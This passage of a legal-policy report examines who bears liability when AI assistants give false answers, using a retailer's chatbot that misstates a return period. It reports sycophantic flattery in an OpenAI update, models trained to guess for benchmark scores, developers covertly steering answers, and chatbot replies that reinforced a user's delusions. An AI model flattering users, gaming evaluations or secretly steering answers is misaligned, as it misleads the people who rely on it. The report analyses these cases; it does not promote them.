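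The new product liability rules already cover software that causes a house fire, so the charger is not the best example of what is missing. The rules leave out financial losses like the customer's. Even the withdrawn directive would have required her to find a national law under which the developer owed her compensation. That is difficult in Germany, for instance, where the general negligence rule covers harm to health and property but not purely financial loss.

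### How contracts move the cost

The retailer can try to recover its payout from the developer, but the developer usually writes the contract. Developers often offer an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses from certain claims. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms indemnify business customers against claims that the model or its outputs infringe intellectual property rights, but not against claims over false statements.

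The same terms make the customer responsible for deciding whether the outputs suit its purpose, and require it to warn its own users to check factual statements. They also generally limit each side's liability to the fees paid over the previous 12 months. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 had a similar indemnity and limit, but also required customers to indemnify OpenAI against claims about applications they had built with its models. Under such a clause, if the customer with the heater sued OpenAI, the retailer might have to cover OpenAI's costs.

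Developers have a fair argument for dividing responsibility this way, since they know what they trained the model on but not how each shop will use it or what the shop's policies are. Retailers can respond that they cannot retrain the model to guess less. A supermarket chain might negotiate better terms, but a small shop will probably have to accept the standard ones.

Firms cannot contract out of their liability to an injured person under the new product liability directive, but they can agree among themselves who ultimately pays. A liable firm that has compensated the victim can seek a contribution from the others under national law. The directive expressly lets a manufacturer waive this right against a very small or small software supplier, so a two-person company could sell software to a supermarket chain without risking bankruptcy over one defect.

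No such protection applies to purely financial losses, so a business can more easily leave them with the customer. In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who gave an AI agent their login details would bear any resulting losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

### What insurers leave out

Insurance may not cover the shortfall. A standard American business liability policy covers injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, so it would not normally pay for late refunds. Since January 2026, insurers have also been able to add generative AI exclusions written by Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wording.

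Policies for professional mistakes are more relevant to the retailer, but they can contain exclusions too. In 2025, the insurer W. R. Berkley introduced an especially broad exclusion for several kinds of policies, including those for professional mistakes. It covers claims about promises made by a chatbot or virtual customer service agent, among others, and the 60-day answer fits that description almost exactly.

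Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI errors. In 2025, the start-up Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a policy that pays if an AI system performs worse than initially expected. The retailer might have a claim if the assistant's share of correct answers fell from 95% to 85%. The retailer probably would not have one if the assistant had always been wrong 5% of the time and "60 days" was one of those errors. Reed Smith advises companies to check what their insurance excludes and whether it covers the indemnities they have promised to others.

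### Who pays for the 60 days?

Suppose the assistant tells 300 customers they have 60 days to return a heater before anyone notices the mistake, and 40 of them return heaters after the actual 14-day period. The retailer refunds US$150 for each heater and resells it for US$50, so it loses US$4,000. It pays the developer US$3,000 a year on standard terms with a 12-month liability limit, and its insurance doesn't cover promises made by chatbots.

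| What went wrong | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| The retailer left an old returns page in the assistant's files | The retailer |
| The model contradicted the correct page, as it occasionally does | The retailer, because the terms warned it about false answers |
| The developer broke a promise in the contract, for example to keep the document search working | The developer pays up to US$3,000 and the retailer the remaining US$1,000 |
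| The developer had negotiated a separate contract guaranteeing correct return periods | The developer, up to the limit in that contract |
| The retailer took good care and refuses refunds, and the law requires fault | The customers |

The retailer usually bears most of the loss, even if the developer could have prevented the error more cheaply. It should therefore ask for a specific promise before it signs, such as a guarantee that the software will display the returns policy word for word. The developer can test for this, so it may be more willing to accept responsibility for such failures than to guarantee that every answer is true.

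The customers in the last row cannot easily claim against the developer instead. They have no contract with it, European product liability law does not cover their loss, and the developer did not know what the assistant had told them.

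## What developers promise about accuracy

The developer of the retailer's assistant also makes its own claims about the model. It may tell the retailer in sales material that the model is 99% accurate, and tell the public in advertisements that the model answers like an expert. A regulator can act against such a claim if it is false, without showing that the developer was responsible for any particular answer, such as "60 days".

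### Claims that a test could check

DoNotPay advertised its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". It told customers that they could sue for assault without a lawyer and generate "perfectly valid legal documents". In September 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired lawyers to check its legal features. DoNotPay settled, and the final order of January 2025 required it to pay US$193,000 and to warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the service's limits. The order also bars the company from claiming that the service performs like a human professional unless it has evidence. Because DoNotPay had nothing to support the comparison with a lawyer, the FTC did not need to find a customer whose document had failed in court.

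Workado sold a tool that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the model behind the tool was suited only to academic writing, although Workado told customers that its training material included blog posts and Wikipedia entries. In an independent test on general writing, the tool was 53% accurate, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

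Workado paid nothing under the August 2025 order, but it must have reliable evidence for any claim about the tool's accuracy at the time it makes the claim, keep that evidence, email its customers about the order and report to the FTC on its compliance. The 98% accuracy figure may have been roughly right for academic papers. If so, Workado made the same mistake as the seller of the ocean plastic bags, whose evidence supported a narrower claim than the one on the label.

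The third case is closest to the retailer's position because the developer made its claims to deployers. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes patients' records for hospital staff, and at least four Texas hospitals used it. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.001%, or one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general investigated under the state's consumer protection law, concluded that the figures were probably inaccurate, and announced a settlement in September 2024. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. For five years, it must explain what any advertised accuracy figure measures and how it was calculated, or have an independent auditor substantiate the figure. It must also tell customers about harmful uses of the software that it knows of or reasonably should know of.

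To be 95% confident of a rate that low, a company would need to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a single severe error. If comparing each one with the patient's record took five minutes, the test would take 25,000 hours. The company can also decide which errors count as "severe". A wrong dose presumably qualifies, but a wrong admission date may not, even if a doctor later relies on it. A hospital can't interpret the figure without the company's definition, so requiring Pieces to publish it was a sensible remedy.

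The retailer likewise learns little from "99% accurate" about how the assistant will handle returns if the developer measured accuracy on general knowledge questions. In Australia, the retailer could itself sue the developer under section 18 over a misleading figure.

### An implied promise about aims

A developer can lead people to believe something about its model without publishing any figure. The FTC argues that developers have done this in its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), proposed on 1 July 2026. In a December 2025 executive order about state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models", President Trump had directed the agency to write such a statement, according to the FTC's (2026) request for comments.

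The FTC's proposed policy statement starts from the claim that AI companies have "explicitly and implicitly" represented that their systems produce the best output reasonably achievable within technological limits, according to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the FTC cites advertising slogans, including Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The FTC concludes that consumers reasonably expect AI systems to aim at truthful and accurate answers, and have "no basis to believe" that undisclosed ideological objectives distort them.

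According to Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services*, a company is likely to deceive its users if it steers its system "toward unexpected objectives" and away from those they set or reasonably expect. The FTC's example is a developer that secretly trains a model to answer factual questions falsely in order to correct what it sees as "historical injustices" in the facts. The company's reasons make no difference, whether it is responding to public pressure, promoting its own political views or trying to comply with a state law.

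The deception also has to matter to consumers' decisions. The FTC argues that it does, because people use these promises to choose between systems. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC is concerned that people may pay for a service that does not work as advertised, or rely on answers made worse by a developer's "hidden agenda."

A developer can avoid the problem by telling users what its system prioritizes. According to the passage reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the disclosure has to make clear that these priorities differ from what users asked for or would otherwise expect. A sentence in the terms of service would not be enough, and a single notice might not be either if later marketing contradicts it. More surprising priorities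 require more prominent and persistent disclosure. The FTC gives little further guidance on wording.

Both sitting commissioners voted to publish the proposal, and the comment period closed on 31 July. At the end of August 2026, the Federal Register still listed it as a proposed statement. Even a final version would only state how the FTC interprets section 5. It would not create new duties, and a court could interpret the law differently.

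### Does the promise cover ordinary mistakes?

The FTC distinguishes steering from hallucination. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) reports that, in the FTC's view, false answers caused by technological limitations do not by themselves raise concerns under section 5, but misrepresenting how often they occur may. Under this approach, the answer "60 days" would not show that the developer had broken its implied promise. The distinction helps the retailer much less, because the retailer told a customer something false about its own returns policy, and the usual deception test still applies to that statement.

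The distinction makes sense if the promise is only about aims, since a system can aim at the truth and still give false answers. But the FTC describes a more demanding promise, to give the best output that technology allows, and many false answers fall short of that. Kalai and colleagues showed that models guess partly because developers train them to do well on tests that reward guessing. If a developer could make its model say "I don't know" more often but leaves it guessing to get a higher score, its users get less reliable answers than the technology allows, and nobody has told them why.

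The developer could reply that a model that declines too many questions is also worse for users. That reply is fair if the developer chose the balance for its users' benefit, but not if it was trying to climb a public ranking. The FTC accepts that AI systems usually pursue several objectives and that consumers often expect this, so it would have to decide which trade-offs are surprising enough to need disclosure. The law firm ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that the proposal fundamentally misunderstands how developers build these systems.

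An assistant's tendency to agree with its users is even harder to classify. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company explained that it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback. It had chosen to train the model partly on users' approval, which made the answers less accurate, but the choice was not ideological. Arnold & Porter describe the FTC's target as intentional, design-based steering. A developer in this position intended the training method but not the false answers it produced.

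Section 5 gives the FTC no obvious reason to excuse that developer. If people believe a model is trying to be accurate but its training has made it favor answers that please them, they are mistaken about the product whether or not the developer planned it. Still, it seems harsh to call advertising deceptive if it ran before anyone noticed the change. The case is much stronger if the developer discovers the problem and keeps advertising the model as truthful.

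The same reasoning applies when a company steers its assistant's answers for profit, although the FTC's examples concern ideology. The retailer could instruct its assistant to favour the heaters with the highest profit margins, much as Trivago favoured offers that earned it higher fees. A customer who asks for the best recommendation probably expects some salesmanship from a shop. But if she asks which heater is cheapest to run and the assistant, to earn a higher margin, names one that costs more to run, the retailer has misled her under the ordinary rules, and the FTC's new theory isn't needed.

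### What do people expect of a model?

The weakest part of the proposal is its evidence about consumers. The FTC relies on a *Forbes* column about Anthropic's research for the figure that people accept AI answers without further fact-checking over 90% of the time. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, objects that this figure may show that people rely on the answers, but not what they think developers train models to do. Sayyed directed the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to 2021. The think tank TechFreedom published his comment, which gives his personal views.

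The FTC's 1983 policy requires the agency to find that a company made an implied claim. If the claim is not reasonably clear from the advertisement, the agency needs outside evidence, such as a survey, that reasonable consumers took the advertisement to make that claim. Sayyed argues that the proposal instead derives a single promise for the whole industry from several companies' slogans. He considers much of the language, such as "Like an expert in your pocket", to be the sort of exaggeration that the FTC normally ignores.

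This objection is convincing for claims about training, which most users have probably never thought about, but less so for simple factual questions. Someone who asks an assistant for a return period surely expects it to try to give the real one, and the FTC would hardly need a survey to establish that. Sayyed himself would limit the theory to things that can be verified, such as whether a system consulted the sources it named. The theory would then cover an assistant that told the customer it had checked the current policy when it hadn't.

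In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), the digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that calling a whole model accurate is as meaningless as calling a search engine's algorithm accurate, though they accept that individual facts in an answer can be right or wrong. They point out that post-training always involves choosing which answers to reward, so there is no neutral, unaltered model from which a developer could depart.

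That is a strong reply to the FTC's general standard, but it doesn't help a developer that knowingly trains a model to give a false date, because identifying that distortion doesn't require knowing what a neutral model would look like.

The groups' better argument concerns the remedy. When a company makes a false claim about its product, the FTC usually orders it to stop making the claim, as it did with DoNotPay and Workado. The groups consider those orders a proper use of section 5. But under the proposal, they argue, a company would have to either build its model to match the FTC's interpretation of its slogans or display a disclaimer. Dropping "truth-seeking" from an advertisement might not be enough to avoid this, because the FTC also bases consumers' expectations on the general purpose of AI systems as tools for solving problems.

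The groups also raise free-speech objections and suggest disclosures they think would be easier to defend. One is to publish a model's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer or deployer gives it before users ask anything. These instructions already exist, so a company would not have to describe its values in the government's words. In a 2026 study the groups cite, 89% of participants supported some transparency about system prompts. A published prompt would reveal an instruction to recommend high-margin heaters, but not a tendency to guess or flatter that came from training.

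### State laws that change an answer

The FTC also argues that federal law overrides, or pre-empts, some state AI laws. It reasons that, although the FTC Act does not expressly displace state law, a state law gives way to the extent that it conflicts with a federal scheme, and that a law requiring a company to deceive its customers would conflict with section 5.

The proposal's main example is Colorado's AI Act, which the state replaced in May 2026 with a revised version that takes effect in January 2027. The original law required companies to avoid outputs that might disadvantage protected groups, and the FTC believes the new one raises many of the same concerns. For example, a developer might sell employers a system for ranking job applicants and adjust the rankings to avoid unequal results. In the FTC's view, employers who expected the most accurate ranking could be deceived if nobody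 told them about the adjustment, and the developer could not use Colorado's law as a defense.

Sayyed's best argument is that the FTC's own remedy, disclosure, lets a developer obey both laws. The developer can adjust its rankings as Colorado requires and tell employers that it has done so. Arnold & Porter note that the FTC could still argue that the state law is an obstacle to federal policy, for example because developers would struggle to explain such adjustments fully. Sayyed answers that the burden of disclosure is not enough for pre-emption. He does agree with the FTC that complying with state law is no defence to a deceptive claim.

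*Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) questions whether employers or applicants would be deceived at all. EPIC, a privacy research group in Washington, argues that reasonable consumers expect companies to obey the law, including laws against discrimination, so a system adjusted to comply would be doing what people expect. EPIC cites polling in which 75% of respondents wanted companies to be required to prove that the AI they use for decisions about jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate.

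The poll is only indirect evidence, because people can want such a law without knowing how a particular system works. The argument is also stronger for decisions about people than for factual questions. A job applicant may well assume that a ranking complies with discrimination law, but someone who asks for the date of a battle does not expect the law to affect the answer. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point out that the FTC has not identified a state law that requires companies to deceive anyone.

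No court had ruled on the pre-emption theory when PPC Land described it in July 2026. In April, xAI had sued Colorado over the original act, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. A federal court then temporarily barred the state's attorney general from enforcing the law. That dispute is about the Constitution, so it may never produce a ruling on the FTC's reading of section 5.

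Even if the theory is right, it changes little for unintended falsehoods. California's AB 316 and Utah's ban on blaming the AI do not require developers to alter true answers, so the FTC would have no reason to object to them.

### Flattery and delusion

The FTC treats ordinary errors as outside its proposal, but state attorneys general have taken a broader view. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Character Technologies, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They used "sycophantic" for outputs that seek a user's approval by flattering them or confirming their doubts and anger, and "delusional" for outputs that are false or likely to mislead, including those that make the software seem human. The attorneys general linked conversations containing such outputs to suicides, killings and psychosis, and warned that companies might be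 breaking state laws on deceptive practices and defective products.

The attorneys general asked the companies to test models for these outputs before release, let independent auditors publish their findings without company approval, and notify users who had seen harmful outputs. They gave the companies until 16 January 2026 to commit to these and other measures.

The definition of "delusional", read literally, includes "60 days", although the attorneys general clearly had worse things in mind. It is too broad to work as a legal standard, since every model sometimes produces false answers. The request to notify users is also hard to meet for ordinary errors, because a developer usually doesn't know which answers were false. It is more realistic for sycophancy, because a developer that finds an update has made its model too agreeable knows when the update was in use and can at least warn everyone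 who used the model then.

The letter has no legal force, but lawsuits on both of its themes soon followed. In January 2026 Kentucky sued Character Technologies, alleging that the company had misrepresented how safe its companion chatbots were for children. That claim resembles the one against DoNotPay because a court can compare what the company told the public with how the product behaved.

In the same week as the letter, the estate of a Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT's answers had reinforced his paranoid beliefs about her. The estate relies mainly on product liability and negligence, so it has to show that OpenAI designed the product defectively or carelessly, or failed to warn about its dangers. It does not need to find an advertisement that promised accuracy.

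## Should liability for assistants depend on fault?

A customer who relied on the 60-day answer can often win without proving that anyone was careless, but a shareholder who relied on the answer about certificates has to prove scienter. Several scholars have proposed rules that would narrow this gap, mostly by judging companies on how they build and run their systems, and few of them want companies to be liable for every false answer.

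### Rules for a speaker without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) compare an AI program to an agent, someone who acts on another person's behalf, as an employee does. Because this agent creates risks for other people but has no intentions, they want courts to apply objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. Where the law requires a human to have acted knowingly, recklessly or on purpose, the firms that design, maintain or use AI would have to act reasonably. Where the law is already stricter, it would stay that way because, they argue, nobody should get a lighter duty by replacing a person with a program.

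Under this proposal, the customer would keep her claims over "60 days" and "carbon neutral", but the shareholder would only have to show that the retailer had been careless with its assistant. Oddly, the company would then owe more for its software's mistake than if its chief executive had carelessly made the same false claim on a call with investors, which would not be fraud. Ayres and Balkin justify this difference by arguing that requirements about state of mind protect human liberty, which software doesn't have. This explains why a blogger deserves more protection than a program, but it is less convincing for an executive announcing company figures. American courts could not make this change to Rule 10b-5 by themselves, because the scienter requirement comes from the wording of the statute behind the rule.

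Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, reach a similar position from defamation law. They find that state-of-mind requirements may in effect exempt AI companies from liability for defaming people, or at least public figures. They would abolish those requirements for AI-generated speech, but they reject strict liability because it could shut down a promising industry. Instead, a company would be liable only if it had not used standard practices for reducing false speech. A safe harbour would protect companies that followed the agreed practices from liability. These practices might include correcting a persistent error after a complaint and limiting what a system tells people about sensitive subjects.

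This proposal would not affect the 60-day answer, since consumer law has no state-of-mind requirement to abolish. If legislators extended the safe harbour to shops, the customer would be worse off, because she would lose whenever the retailer had followed standard practice. The shareholder would be better off, especially if someone had already complained about the same false answer. A safe harbour also needs an outside body to choose the practices. Otherwise the largest developers would in effect set their own standard, as critics of the *Walters* decision feared.

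In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) are more concerned with "careless speech" than with obvious hallucinations. They use the term for plausible, confident answers containing small inaccuracies, oversimplifications or bias, which even experts may miss and which could gradually degrade what a society knows. They searched EU law for duties to tell the truth and found few, mostly limited to particular sectors, professions or state institutions. They therefore propose a new duty for providers of general-purpose models and of commercial applications built on them. According to a University of Oxford summary (2024), providers would have to be open about their training data and their models' limitations, and build fact checking and confidence scores into answers.

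A low confidence score beside "60 days" might have led the customer to check the returns page. "Carbon neutral" is closer to what Wachter and her colleagues have in mind, because few customers would question such a familiar phrase. But the duty they propose is meant to prevent harm that is spread across society and hard to measure, so it would suit a regulator better than a customer who wants her money back. It is also easier to apply to a return period, which the retailer's own policy settles, than to which heater is best for the environment. For contested subjects, they want open, democratic processes to help determine what counts as reliable, which would be difficult for a heater retailer to arrange.

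*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) proposes a standard for the statement itself, under which AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognized this. "60 days" would be a negligent falsehood if the assistant had the correct policy in its files. It would not be one if the retailer had left only an old page there promising 60 days, because the assistant could not have detected the mistake, though the retailer would still have been careless. The standard is therefore useful for testing and certifying assistants, but it isn't enough to decide who should compensate the customer.

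### What 5,000 misleading answers cost

Suppose the retailer's assistant has one million conversations a year and gives a misleading answer in 0.5% of them, or 5,000. If one in ten of those customers relies on the answer, and each of these 500 people loses €40, the total loss is €20,000 a year.

Under strict liability, the retailer pays the €20,000 if all 500 customers claim. Under negligence, it pays that amount only if it was careless; otherwise the customers bear the loss.

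Strict liability and negligence both give the retailer a reason to take cheap precautions. If displaying the returns policy word for word costs €3,000 a year and prevents €12,000 of losses, a strictly liable retailer will do it to save €9,000. A retailer liable only for negligence will do it because a court would probably call the retailer careless if it didn't.

Strict liability and negligence differ more in how they affect a retailer's decision whether to use an assistant at all. Suppose the assistant still causes €8,000 of losses a year after the retailer takes reasonable precautions. If it saves the retailer only €5,000 a year compared with an ordinary search page, the retailer and its customers would together be better off with the search page. A strictly liable retailer would choose the search page, but under negligence a careful retailer would keep the assistant because its customers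 would bear the €8,000.

Expecting customers to check the answers would save them little for the time it takes. If each of the million conversations led to one minute of checking, customers would spend about 16,700 hours to avoid €20,000 of losses, or €1.20 per hour. Negligence claims are also expensive to decide. In a dispute over €40, expert evidence about how thoroughly a retailer tested its software would cost more than the amount at stake.

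### A fix that only the developer can make

Now suppose the developer supplies 200 retailers like this one, none of which has taken precautions yet. Their customers lose €4 million a year in total. The developer could halve the errors by spending €1 million on retraining the model. This would prevent €2 million of losses in the first year, so the fix is worth making.

If only the retailers are liable, the developer saves nothing in damages by making the fix, so it has a reason to make it only if the retailers will pay for it. The fix would save each retailer €10,000. The developer could recover its costs by charging all 200 an extra €5,000, or by offering the better model as a premium product and selling it to at least 100 of them for an extra €10,000. Contracts can therefore produce the right result even when the developer isn't liable.

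Retailers who are liable for their assistants' mistakes often won't pay the developer for a better model. A small shop can't easily verify that a new model will make half as many mistakes about its products. If the developer gives the improved model to everyone, each retailer can wait for the others to pay. Retailers will also pay only to avoid claims that customers bring, and few people sue over €40. Suppose an improvement costs the developer €1 million and would prevent €2 million in losses to the customers of 200 retailers. If one customer in five claims, the improvement saves each retailer €2,000, so together they would pay at most €400,000 and the developer would not make it.

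| Who is liable | Who bears the €4 million without the fix, if everyone claims | Does the developer make the fix? |
|---|---|---|
| Retailers, strictly | Retailers | Only if enough of them pay for it |
| Retailers, for negligence | Customers, if the retailers were careful | Probably not, unless careful retailers have to buy better models |
| Developer, strictly | Developer | Yes |
| Developer, for negligence | Developer, if a court learns that the fix was available | Probably |

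If the developer alone were strictly liable, retailers would have little reason to delete old returns pages. It seems better to let the customer claim from the retailer without proving fault, and let the retailer recover from the developer when the model caused the error. The two firms would then argue about the cause, which they can do far more easily than the customer can. Ayres and Balkin also divide responsibility along the supply chain, though their example is defamation. A firm that trains a model, one that adapts it and one that offers it to the public would each owe a duty suited to its role.

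### Would strict liability silence assistants?

A company that has to pay for every false answer may give fewer answers, including fewer true and useful ones. This risk is small for the retailer, since €20,000 spread over a million conversations is two cents each. The retailer should keep answering if an average conversation earns it more than that. It might stop the assistant from discussing a few dangerous subjects, such as repairing the heater's wiring, but customers would be safer asking an electrician about those.

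A good answer to a medical question from a free general-purpose assistant may be worth a great deal to the user but earn the developer almost nothing, while one bad answer could cost the developer a large sum in damages. Strict liability would therefore encourage the developer to withhold many valuable answers. This is a good reason to hold developers of general-purpose assistants liable only when they are careless, even if shops are strictly liable for what their assistants tell customers about the shops' goods and terms.

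The free-speech objection also depends on the kind of assistant. In 2023, the US Supreme Court held that a state prosecuting someone for online threats must show the speaker had some awareness that the words were threatening, because people would otherwise censor themselves. Ayres and Balkin reply that software does not censor itself out of fear. That is true, but developers can make it cautious, which has much the same effect on users. Henderson and colleagues warn that broad defamation liability could lead to systems that say only positive things about people, or nothing at all, and so conceal the truth about, for example, a sexual predator.

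Ayres and Balkin also consider listeners' right to receive information. They argue that the First Amendment usually gives speech the same protection whether a court looks at the speaker's rights or the listener's, so listeners' interests don't justify a state-of-mind requirement for software. This argument concerns which legal standard the Constitution requires, and leaves open whether listeners would be worse off if developers became too cautious.

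None of this helps the retailer much, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. American courts have drawn a similar distinction for publications that cause physical harm. Henderson and colleagues recount that one court refused to hold the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia liable for depicting a deadly mushroom as edible, but that courts have held makers of aeronautical charts strictly liable for errors. A pilot uses a chart much like an instrument. An error in a return period has less serious consequences, but the customer uses the period in a similar way, to decide by what date she must act.

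### Section 230

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 could block liability even if a court accepted every argument for imposing it. The section generally protects online services from liability for content that someone else provided. For example, a social network is usually not liable for a user's defamatory post. Whether the section covers an assistant depends on who provided the content of its answer.

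The retailer could hardly claim section 230 immunity for the "60 days" statement, because nobody else had written that its customers had 60 days. It would have a better argument if the assistant had quoted a manufacturer's false claim word for word. A company may therefore have the best chance of immunity if its assistant copies other firms' claims without checking them, which the rules on environmental claims discourage.

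Henderson and colleagues criticize this incentive. A system that reproduces a harmful passage from someone else's website might be immune under section 230, while one trained to avoid such passages might not be, because more of its text would be the developer's own. They oppose blanket immunity for generative AI. They also oppose a rule that section 230 never applies to it, because that rule could spread to other services and make some models impossible to offer.

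Their solution uses another part of section 230, which protects companies that remove objectionable material in good faith. They argue that a developer should not face greater liability because it tried to remove false speech. Developers would also have less reason to avoid testing, since they could correct what they found without making their legal position worse. This reading is contestable, because training a model to answer differently is not obviously the same as removing material. A 2023 Senate bill would have excluded generative AI from section 230, but it lapsed when that Congress ended.

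### Australia keeps its no-fault rule

The Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) concluded that hallucination "does not warrant a re-examination" of the law's no-fault ban on misleading conduct, and that businesses must make sure the technology they use is fit for its purpose. It rejected an argument from some participants that the ban could discourage businesses, especially small ones, from using AI systems that hallucinate.

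The strict rule is less hard on small shops than it first appears, because the expected loss grows with use. In the numerical example, a shop with 10,000 conversations a year would cause about €200 of losses. Each affected customer loses €40, the same as at a large retailer. The greater danger to a small shop is a single large claim that its insurance excludes.

The Treasury accepted that small businesses are less able to assess AI systems and pointed to a remedy against the supplier. In its example, a small business pays a large supplier A$1,000 a month for a customer service chatbot that misleads customers. The business is liable to those customers, but Australia's consumer guarantees also protect businesses that buy goods or services for less than A$100,000. The business may therefore be able to recover from the supplier if the malfunction breached the guarantee that the product is fit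 for purpose.

This is close to the division of costs that the numerical example supports, but the remedy may be weaker than it looks because a supplier could argue that a chatbot with an ordinary error rate is fit for its purpose. Australian law also lets suppliers limit their liability for products that households do not ordinarily buy, which probably include a shop's customer service chatbot.

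The Australian Treasury found little else that needed changing. It suggested clarifying when software counts as "goods" and which firms count as its manufacturers. It found too little evidence to justify a presumption of causation like the one in the EU's abandoned AI Liability Directive. It received no evidence that the rules for attributing conduct and knowledge to companies were unsuitable for AI, but said they might need another look for agentic AI, which carries out tasks with little supervision. The Treasury says Australia's consumer affairs ministers have agreed to keep monitoring the law, and the federal, state and territory governments will consider the findings.

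### New York's bills

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), a pending bill, would address the heater example almost directly. It covers chatbots that a business uses instead of human representatives. The business could not disclaim liability if its chatbot gave a user in New York materially misleading or incorrect information that caused financial loss or other demonstrable harm, even if the business had told the user that they were talking to a machine. The business would also be responsible for ensuring that the chatbot's information matched its formal policies and product details.

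The bill does not mention fault. It bans businesses from disclaiming liability, which is not quite the same as creating it, but a court would probably read the bill as imposing liability without fault. A business could avoid liability by correcting the information and substantially curing the harm within 30 days of being notified. If the customer complained about "60 days", the retailer could accept the heater back and owe nothing more. She could use the bill against the "carbon neutral" answer if she had paid extra because of it. The shareholder could also try to use the bill, since it covers any user in the state and does not require scienter, but the retailer would have to cover the trading loss to cure that harm.

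The 30-day rule settles small disputes quickly, but it weakens the incentive to prevent them because the retailer pays only the customers who complain. The bill also excludes developers that license their technology to the business, so the €1 million fix would again depend on contracts.

The Assembly's original version applied only to organizations with more than 20 employees (New York State Senate, *Assembly Bill A222A*, 2025), but the Senate's version has no such exemption. Neither has passed. PRIA's bill tracker, *Relates to liability for misleading, incorrect, contradictory or harmful information*, lists the Assembly bill as in committee, with its last action in March 2026. The Senate bill went to a committee in January 2026. Both will lapse when the legislative session ends at the end of the year, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

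A second proposal, a New York bill, would make businesses liable if their chatbots gave substantive advice that only a licensed professional, such as a lawyer, may give. It also excludes developers that merely license the technology (Yolin, *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*, 2026). The original bill went to the state Senate's Rules Committee in June 2026 (LegiScan, *NY S07263*, 2025). A new version introduced in August is in the same committee (New York State Senate, *Senate Bill S10675*, 2026).

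New York's legislature did pass a more modest bill, by a nearly unanimous vote, that would have required generative AI systems to display a clear notice that their output may be inaccurate. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it in November 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). She objected that it applied to every generative AI system regardless of context, including artistic content that nobody expects to be factual, and that it might violate free-speech protections. Trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against it. One of its sponsors, Clyde Vanel, hopes to agree on a compromise in 2027.

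The veto does not necessarily mean the liability bill would fail in the same way. That bill is narrower in that it mainly concerns businesses whose chatbots replace staff and cause measurable harm. Hochul's objection about artistic content would hardly apply to a chatbot that misstates a shop's return period.

States can also act without new statutes. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under existing consumer protection laws, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults. Courts may therefore have to decide how those laws apply to a developer's own assistant before New York's legislature votes on liability for other parties' assistants.
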